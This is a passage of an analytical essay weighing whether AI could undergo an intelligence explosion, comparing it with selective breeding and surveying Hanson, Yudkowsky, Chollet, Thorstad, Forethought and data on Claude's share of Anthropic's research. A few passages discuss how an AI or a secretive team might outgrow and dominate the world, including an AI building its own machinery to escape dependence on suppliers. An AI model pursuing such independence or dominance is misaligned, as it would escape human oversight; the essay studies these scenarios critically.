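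### Whether the advantages hold for today's models

The argument that machines escape the limits on human breeding relies on five supposed advantages over people: an editable design, exact copying, no childhood, quick testing and no need for parents' consent. Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about these advantages before today's large language models existed. These models are networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets automatically.

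A developer can change any weight exactly, but doesn't know which ones to change to make a model more capable. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by altering the weights in a single layer. But nobody can make a model generally better at mathematics this way, just as nobody knows which thousands of genetic variants to edit in an embryo to raise intelligence.

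The training recipe is much easier to edit than the trained model, whose design people can hardly edit at all. People wrote the recipe's code and chose its data, so they can read and change both, although they usually have to run an experiment to find out whether a change helps. AI can work on the recipe too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives several examples, including an AI system that found a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the calculation that takes up most of a training run.

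Copying does give machines a very large advantage. Brilliant parents can't have a child who is a copy of either of them, but a trained model is a file that can be copied with all its abilities. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of one), and running the model takes about two. Computers that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could therefore generate 45 trillion in the next three, or almost 6 million a second, which is enough for over 100,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Grace's objection still doesn't remove this source of spare hardware, because the developers had been using those computers for training.

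Leopold Aschenbrenner took the idea further in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. One chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, forecast that hundreds of millions of AI researchers could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. But copies of one model probably share its blind spots, and large numbers of researchers often duplicate each other's work. Forethought describes an economic model that allows for this:

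dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of AI researchers and δ is their productivity. Duplicated work makes λ less than 1, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. However, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers, so L equals the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Substituting this gives

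dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth is faster than exponential even with a fixed number of computers. A human population can't double its researchers just by having a better idea. But every researcher in the model is equally capable, so Forethought calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

A new copy also needs no childhood, because it starts with everything the original learned. But it is no more intelligent than the original. Making a more intelligent model usually means training a new one or training the old one further, and a full training run takes months and is expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If a machine generation takes six months, 56 still fit into one human generation.

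Some writers expect the machine generation to keep shrinking. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky in which researchers double computing speed every two years of their own working time. If AI researchers run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Forethought shows that when improvement comes in separate rounds, it cannot become infinite in finite time unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero, which Forethought considers highly unlikely. It estimates that a round takes decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. Those software changes would probably stop producing improvements if the model itself stayed the same. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from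 Forethought, treats better software as only one of several possible feedback loops.

Growth could still be very rapid even with a minimum time for each round of improvement. If each round took a month and brought a 10 percent gain, ability would more than triple every year. Having no childhood is therefore an advantage for today's models, even though developers have to wait for each training run.

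Models can also be tested much faster than people. A company can put thousands of questions to a new model in a day, while parents who choose an embryo have to wait about ten years for a reliable IQ score. Developers can try an idea on a small model first, which gives an early but imperfect forecast of the full-sized model's performance, much as a DNA test does for a newborn calf.

But the quick tests can mislead, as Tryon's maze did. A model may have seen the questions during training, or may be good only at the kinds of problem that a computer can mark. Forethought notes that much recent progress came from training on such problems, and that performance may level off where computers cannot check the answers. It also discusses the time horizon, a measure from the AI-testing organisation METR based on how long a task takes a person. A model that perfectly completed every task of the kind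 in METR's test would have an infinite time horizon, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Thinking faster would not remove all the waiting either. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Bostrom's book, cites Yudkowsky's point that a machine a million times as fast as a brain could do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. But if its next experiment were a three-month training run on the same computers, it would still wait three months for the result. So machines can be tested quickly on short tasks with clear answers, but much less so on the ability to do a long research project.

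Finally, improving machines does not require parents' consent. Developers can discard a thousand trial models without stopping anyone from having children, so this advantage holds completely for today's models. Developers still need money, electricity and permission to operate. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivation, because people might decide against it or forbid it, and machines might not want to build their own successors. The cadets and staff he discussed this with at the West Point military academy agreed that the US government would not prevent it, since a foreign power might then achieve it first. Forethought mentions partial restrictions, such as compulsory pauses and a limit on how much more capable AI may become each month. Such rules would restrict a few companies rather than half the parents in a country, but they would work only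 if every country able to train the most advanced models enforced them.

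## The view that improvement comes from whole societies

Some economists, engineers and AI researchers think improvement comes from whole societies. On this view, Caplan and Chiang, who doubt that a mind can improve itself, and Chalmers and Yudkowsky, who think a machine might, are all wrong to focus on individual minds. People 10,000 years ago probably had about the same inborn intelligence as people today, yet they couldn't cure an infection or predict an eclipse. We can because we have the tools, institutions, trade and knowledge that later generations built up.

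Improvement by whole societies is much faster than breeding. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so in the 28 years of one human generation it grows to about 3.6 times its size, partly because there are more people. If people have been improving themselves this way, machines will probably improve the same way, as part of an economy in which thousands of firms build on each other's work.

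In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes a 2010 example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described the chipmaker Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself. Its engineers design chips on computers, and better chips make better computers, which can run more detailed simulations and take over more of the design work. But this loop hasn't led to runaway growth. Naam noted that Intel and Google grew more slowly in percentage terms as they got larger, and concluded that something usually slows positive feedback down.

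A company's growth is a poor measure of how fast its products improve, since a chipmaker's sales can level off while its chips keep getting better. Vinding's own argument seems stronger. He says that even with a million times as many programmers, chip production and energy would soon limit progress. We would then have to expand the whole economy, so asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

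### Hanson's case against a runaway team

Robin Hanson has developed this view in the most detail. In the Econlib post, Caplan agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would give no dramatic advantage to whoever built one first. Hanson replied in 2013 with the post *Value Explosions Are Rare*, which explains Caplan's intuition to non-economists.

As we get more of one good thing, it usually helps us less and less to get other good things. There are exceptions, such as when a company adds a feature to its product, wins customers, and spends the money on another feature, which wins more customers. Hanson says such loops are rare and soon "run out of steam", so an investor should ask for concrete signs that a particular company is different. He names two large classes of exception. One is destruction, since a fire in one small part of a house can burn down the rest. The other is the world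 as a whole, where many small improvements have usually made further improvements easier. Hanson admits he has no good model of why.

Hanson thinks the world can keep speeding up, but he doubts that a small part of it can get far ahead of the rest. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means a sudden takeoff. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools only to make better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

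The closest real case Hanson knew of was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team spent years doing this. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thinks that even a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference to the team, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

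Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He also expected AI projects with different goals to share less than Engelbart did. Engelbart is only one example, and his tools didn't invent anything themselves, but his head start was about as good as anyone could have, and it still wasn't enough.

If such a team starts with a millionth of the world's output, it needs about 20 more doublings than everyone else to catch up. To do this in three months, it would have to double its output every four or five days, even if the rest of the world didn't grow at all. If its discoveries leak out and everyone grows equally fast, it never catches up.

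Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, where he compares the scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot" and lists fifteen reasons to doubt it. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. Several of the reasons are about AI. Hanson says that in sixty years of research, the overall design of a system has mattered only modestly, and better algorithms seem to have followed better hardware. Other reasons are about people. He says that humans seem to have overtaken other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

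The list is too compressed to assess easily. A reader, Romeo Stevens, complained that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. The claim about design now looks doubtful, because the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers published in 2017, made a large difference to language models. But other companies soon used it too, which supports Hanson's view that important innovations spread.

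Hanson does expect machines to surpass people, and he thinks this could make the whole economy grow extremely fast. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, the podcaster Liron Shapira says that in Hanson's main scenario the economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to two months. At that rate, the economy would grow 64-fold in a year. Hanson reaches such numbers by comparing past eras. He estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years since industry took over. If the next change speeds up growth by a similar factor, the doubling time will be between three weeks and three months.

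Two changes of era are very little to extrapolate from. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also questions the method. Someone who expects to finish a project in a month should take notice if similar projects took a year, but the critic thinks such comparisons only help to correct a known bias. It doesn't follow that past trends tell us how fast a new kind of mind could improve. This objection counts against both Hanson's two-month figure and his confidence that no single project will take off alone.

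### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In the 2017 essay where he denied that general intelligence exists, François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In a later interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says he was questioning the definition of intelligence that the idea assumes. He thinks a brain is only one part of the system that solves problems, and the rest includes a body, an upbringing and a civilization. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully learn to speak. If the brain were what mattered most, he argued, people with extremely high IQs would be taking over the world.

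Chollet concluded that civilization as a whole, not any individual, will build superhuman AI, with the help of books, computers, mathematics and countless people. He argued that a superhuman AI will contribute to this common effort but will be no more able to design its successor alone than a person is.

Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in his reply for MIRI. He accepts that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but says it doesn't follow that it needs decades. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. Human children need other people partly because our ancestors always had them around, and an engineer could design a mind without this need.

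Yudkowsky argues that people with high IQs have nearly the same kind of brain as everyone else. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his limits are weak evidence about a mind that much larger or faster. Someone who reasoned the same way from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee would have concluded that no human could walk on the Moon. His argument seems right, and it weakens any argument that infers the limits of machines from the range of human ability.

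His answer on civilization is less decisive. He points out that after three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go. So a single system can outdo a civilization at some tasks. But AlphaGo Zero needed an environment too. It played about 4.9 million games in those three days, as many as 90 professionals would play in 50 years if each played three a day. It could do this because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and tell who has won. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects on patients, or the next large AI model, with so little computation.

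Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who voted on their moves online. Yudkowsky takes this to show how inefficiently human brains combine. The game does show that voting is a poor way to play chess, but Kasparov was also drawing on a society's knowledge, because he had learned from coaches, books and the games of earlier masters.

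Chollet also said that science improves itself yet advances at a steady pace, with no more progress in physics from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this for recent science and blamed bureaucracy, but countered that the world economy has grown exponentially. Since far more physicists worked in the second half of the century, steady progress would mean that the average physicist achieved less.

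### Thorstad's demand for more evidence

David Thorstad thinks this is normal for research, and makes it one of his five reasons for scepticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. His first reason is that advocates of the hypothesis predict extraordinary growth, which requires extraordinary evidence. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

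Growth can follow such a curve for a while and then stop following it. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population, which was growing faster each year. By their model, the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, whoever is working on it. That is plausible, but a million new researchers could still make many discoveries before good ideas became scarce.

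His third reason is bottlenecks. If a share s of some work keeps its old speed and everything else goes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of the work that keeps its old speed | Overall speed-up if the rest goes 1,000 times faster |
| --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 10 percent | 10 times |
| 2 percent | 48 times |
| 0.1 percent | 500 times |

The same arithmetic limited the enhanced children, who could shorten the laboratory work but not their successors' childhoods. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster. That assumes only about 2 percent of their work is waiting for things that don't speed up, such as experiments on computers that are no faster than before. Yudkowsky expected them to choose smaller experiments, and he thinks intelligent agents generally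 find ways around bottlenecks. He says the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. Thorstad would answer that finding ways around bottlenecks takes time too.

The fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are now about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect progress in chips made the present way to slow down, but they are weaker evidence about how much software could improve.

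Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

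But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against any given opponent by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 points, the rating rises in a straight line with each doubling, but the odds improve tenfold after eight doublings and a hundredfold after sixteen. Thorstad could correctly reply that neither number measures intelligence, but then the chess results aren't evidence that intelligence grows slowly either. He invites his opponents to propose a better measure, and METR's time horizon is one possibility.

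The scale also matters in Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom based his explosive model on the assumption that a roughly constant research effort had kept doubling the power of computers. Thorstad objects that the effort needed to sustain this doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and infers that improvement was getting harder. He is right about the effort, but if chips doubled their transistors every two years, they had about three million times as many by 2014, so the effort per added transistor had fallen enormously. By Bostrom's definition, recalcitrance was still dropping. Thorstad's objection therefore works only if intelligence grows far more slowly than transistor counts, and we can't settle whether it does from the chess ratings.

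I think Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't shown that explosive growth would last. But his evidence mostly concerns human researchers, whose numbers grew by a few percent a year, so it doesn't show what would happen if researchers were easy to copy.

### A society made of machines

Even if Hanson and Chollet are right that progress needs a large community, AI systems could form one. A company could run many copies of a model as programmers, experimenters, reviewers and managers, and the copies could build shared tools and keep shared records. This community could grow as fast as people could supply it with computers.

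Hanson told Shapira that spreading innovations matters more for growth than making them. Innovations spread slowly among people. Farming, for example, took several thousand years to cross Europe. Shapira replies that inside one giant AI, one part could pass an innovation to another in less than a millisecond. That would remove a major delay, but societies also have to find out which innovations work. Rival laboratories repeat each other's experiments, and customers stop buying bad products. Copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so a mistake could spread among them as quickly as a discovery.

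Some researchers therefore accept that improvement comes from a whole society and still expect it to be very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If that means five years, research would have to go 20 times faster, and by the formula above, less than 5 percent of the work could stay at its present speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a milder version that many people in AI safety find plausible, in which a century's progress takes a decade. In that case, almost 10 percent of the work could stay at its present speed. Clinical trials and power station construction may well make up more than this, unless AI researchers find ways to replace them.

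This leaves Hanson's claim that a small part of the world can't outgrow the rest. Shapira objects that humans have already done so, because the human economy grew while apes lost their habitat. Humans could outgrow apes because they didn't need anything apes produced. But if a group of AI systems had to buy its chips, electricity and machine parts from everyone else, its growth would depend on how fast its suppliers could expand. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to escape this dependence by designing its own biological or molecular machinery. It would first have to get that machinery built and working, though, probably with equipment and materials from the existing economy.

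## What the disagreement turns on, and the evidence

Caplan, Chalmers and Hanson could all accept the arithmetic of breeding and still disagree about machines, because they disagree about whether the system being improved also does the improving, how long each round of improvement takes, and whether the difficulty of further gains grows faster than the effort put into them. By autumn 2026 researchers had begun to measure all three for AI, though much of the data came from AI companies.

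### Does the product do the improving?

The breeder's equation has no term for the breeders' ability, so equally strong selection in every generation gives steady gains. The programme that breeds from the top tenth gains about 10.5 points per generation once its rate has stabilised. The gains would accelerate only if the children became better geneticists than their predecessors and worked on the programme themselves.

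Better geneticists might help less than we would expect. In the breeders' formula for yearly gain, i × r × σ_A / L, they could mainly raise r, the accuracy with which they pick good parents. If heritability is 0.5, an IQ test has an accuracy of 0.71, and no method can exceed 1. Perfect accuracy would raise the first generation's gain from 13.2 points to 18.6. For a larger gain, they would need a different method, such as editing genes instead of choosing parents.

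Suppose the breeders kept finding better methods, so that each generation's gain was 10 percent larger than the last. If the first gain was 10.5 points, the total after ten generations would be 167 points instead of 105. The gains would be accelerating, but the programme would still have taken 280 years.

AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index measuring how much of this work AI does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.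 More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

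So Claude models were rating Claude's own contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the industry's lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change. A task counts as "led" only when it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to it.

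Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the "clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the figures measure Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

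*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects some more direct estimates. In a survey by METR, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. I'm wary of such reports because in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging the effect.

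Output figures have a different weakness, which is that more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people also have to review that code, and their review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

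Results from tests of the models' research ability are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. In comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, while Claude models from 2025 had only matched the human researchers.

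AI therefore does a growing part of the work of improving AI, whereas a child born in a breeding programme could not help to improve the next generation for decades. But Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that no AI can yet design and develop its successor alone, and that such a system is "not inevitable".

### Genes, culture and cooperation

It also matters which part of the system improves. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), discusses how AI might get from human-level ability (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI). Hutter, whose definition of an intelligence explosion came up earlier, is a co-author. The paper compares the ways AI could improve itself with the ways human abilities have grown.

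| Kind of improvement | In people | In AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic | DNA, which changes slowly over many generations | Program code and chip designs |
| Cultural | Textbooks, tools and scientific papers | Software, proofs and other output that later models can learn from or look up |
| Cooperative | Specialised jobs, which free some people to do research | Groups of AI agents that divide up the work |

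Einstein relied on genes for his human brain, on culture for the work of earlier physicists, and on cooperation for his food, which other people grew. Genewein and colleagues think culture and cooperation have done the most to raise human abilities in the recent past, because genetic change is so slow. They suggest that genetic improvement could matter far more for AI than it has for humans, because AI systems can edit their own "genes" quickly and precisely.

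In these terms, Yudkowsky expects machines to gain most from the genetic kind of improvement, which people could hardly use. Hanson expects the cultural and cooperative kinds to remain the most important, as they have been for people. The researcher Beren Millidge, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, gives Hanson some support by arguing that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If Millidge is right, a large part of AI's recent improvement has come from learning from better material.

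Even so, cultural improvement works differently in machines. Children can't inherit what their parents learned, but a new model can train on the best work of an older one. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess and shogi as well as Go, with no change to its basic design. But models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. As for cooperation, Genewein and colleagues think today's groups of AI agents gain mainly by working in parallel, while human groups also gain a great deal from specialisation.

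They also describe a possible limit on cultural improvement, which they call the abstraction barrier. If a model were trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton, they think it would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. It would have to form new concepts and test them, and many of those tests would be limited by the speed of physical processes. This seems plausible, but the same limit applies to people. Nobody in 1650 could have worked out general relativity either, and human society needed more than two centuries to do it.

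### How long is a cycle?

At 28 years a generation, a century contains between three and four human generations. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or roughly one numbered generation every two and a half years. At that rate, about 40 would fit into a century and about eleven into one human generation. Smaller updates come much more often, and OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026.

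Release dates are only a rough guide to the length of the loop, which runs from when an AI can start to help until its help produces a better AI. A company can use a new model internally before selling it. But if an AI finds a better way of training, the company might not use it until the next large training run.

AI developers can also add researchers much faster. The eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites took decades, and people need years of training. Genewein and colleagues think a company with capable AI researchers could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

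These researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. AI researchers also run on computers, which leaves fewer computers for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. It therefore matters how much extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

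Genewein and colleagues also expect the experiments to get bigger. Better chips still need factories. The world's AI computing power has recently doubled about every seven months, but that growth depends on investors, power stations and planning permission as well as on AI. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

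All this could lengthen the machine cycle considerably without bringing it close to the human one. If a round of AI improvement took five years, at least five rounds would still fit into one human generation.

### Do returns fall faster than effort grows?

Short cycles don't guarantee an explosion, because the gains could shrink. We can see what would have to happen by going back to Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of improvement is effort divided by recalcitrance. Let effort be proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and let recalcitrance be proportional to I^a. Then

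dI/dt = c × I / I^a = c × I^(1−a)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent a measures how quickly improvement gets harder, since doubling I multiplies recalcitrance by 2^a. If I starts at 1, the solution is

I(t) = (1 + act)^(1/a)

except when a is 0, where it is the ordinary exponential e^(ct). The table uses c = 0.1 a year.

| Exponent a | Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | I after 10 years | I after 40 years | Growth |
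| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | Falls | 4 | Already infinite | Explosion in finite time |
| 0 | Stays the same | 2.7 | 55 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | Rises more slowly than effort | 2.25 | 9 | Between steady and exponential |
| 1 | Rises as fast as effort | 2 | 5 | Steady |
| 2 | Rises faster than effort | 1.7 | 3 | Slowing |

In the top row the formula becomes 1 / (1 − 0.05t)², which is infinite after 20 years, so the model must fail before then. In the next three rows the system grows without slowing down, but only the exponential case looks much like an explosion. The five cases look alike early on, with every system between 1.7 and 4 after ten years.

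Breeding with constant selection also gives steady growth, but for a different reason. The effort put into selection doesn't increase as the population becomes more intelligent, so the gains don't compound.

Benthall made the case for rising recalcitrance, in a model that approaches the steady growth of the a = 1 row. He calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, because it depends on what the system is trying to improve. He therefore looks at one ability that any intelligent system needs, which is prediction. He imagines a machine that starts with some assumptions (a prior) and updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule. It could improve in four ways:

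- It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were exact.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but without evidence it could find one only by luck.
- It could collect more or better data, which has no obvious limit but depends on the world outside the machine.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't get much better at prediction just by changing itself. He is right that it needs hardware and data from outside. But he shows only where improvement must end, not how close present systems are to that point. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So the algorithms of 2019 were very far from any limit, and we don't know how far today's are.

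### How economists state the condition

Economists who study research ask almost the same question using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Suppose AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, needing 1 percent less computing for the same result. If researchers then make further improvements more than 1 percent faster, growth speeds up in percentage terms, and if the increase is smaller, growth slows. This elasticity is 1 − a in the equation above, so the economists' threshold of 1 is the same as a = 0.

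Cunningham and colleagues call growth above the threshold a "self-sustaining acceleration", because it needs no extra staff or computing power from outside. They note that the elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which agrees with Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find.

AI might be different because, as in Forethought's model, better algorithms also let AI do more of the research. Suppose the elasticity would be 0.5 without this effect, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes a system 2 percent more capable on some scale, and each 1 percent of capability speeds up research by 0.3 percent. AI's help then adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which raises the total to 1.1, just above the threshold of 1. If a shortage of experiments cut the 0.3 to 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and the acceleration would stop.

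Much of the public argument mixes up different conditions that people call "recursive self-improvement". In a research note, METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for a fully automatic process, and others only for faster-than-exponential growth. A company could automate all its research and still have its growth slow because good ideas were running out. Its growth could also become faster than exponential while people still did part of the work.

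The same reasoning applies to a whole economy in which AI helps produce goods and some of the income pays for more computers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, estimate that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, including research, and that 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating a task in making final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other fields.

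The 13 percent figure looks low mainly because of the assumption that more AI work can always partly make up for a shortage of human work. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks and the amount of AI work grows a thousandfold, output in their kind of model grows by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5. If instead every product needs the same human tasks as before and people do them no faster, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important, but they think AI could overcome them if it kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that growth just above the threshold might take decades to become dramatic.

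Anthropic's 26 percent therefore doesn't mean that we have passed the model's 13 percent threshold. The index covers one company's research, where people still supervise the tasks, while the threshold applies to tasks that AI has taken over throughout the economy.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for AI research alone. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their reasoning amounts to this:

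1. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the past relationship between computing power and scores suggests that new models will gain about 0.065 ECI points.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. So when algorithms are 1 percent better, it takes about 1 percent more research effort to keep up the same rate of progress.
3. For AI to supply that effort, 0.065 points must make research 1 percent more productive. That is about 15 percent for each full point.

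The economists then compared this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, it has grown by about 9 percent for each point. The economists conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

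The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. That figure also covers only people's work, which is one part of what research needs. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive multiplies the total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3 percent a point.

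But an average could also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points of model improvement and doubled again over the last 4. The second doubling would be a gain of about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out, and a company would need careful experiments to find out.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate if the rest of the calculation stays the same.

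| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research productivity needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, for the largest models | 18 percent |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 13 percent |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 7 percent |

With the last estimate, even the average of 9 percent would exceed the threshold. However, if algorithms have recently improved that fast, research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. I think we can conclude only that the feedback is probably still too weak. In the METR note, two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

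The estimates differ partly because researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They estimate how much of the improvement in models came from more computing power, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Recent estimates are especially uncertain because companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

Another problem is that new algorithms seem to help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the computing power for training, and capability

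C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A company with a fixed stock of computers would then stall, however good its AI researchers were. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have larger computers every year. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for and find different algorithms.

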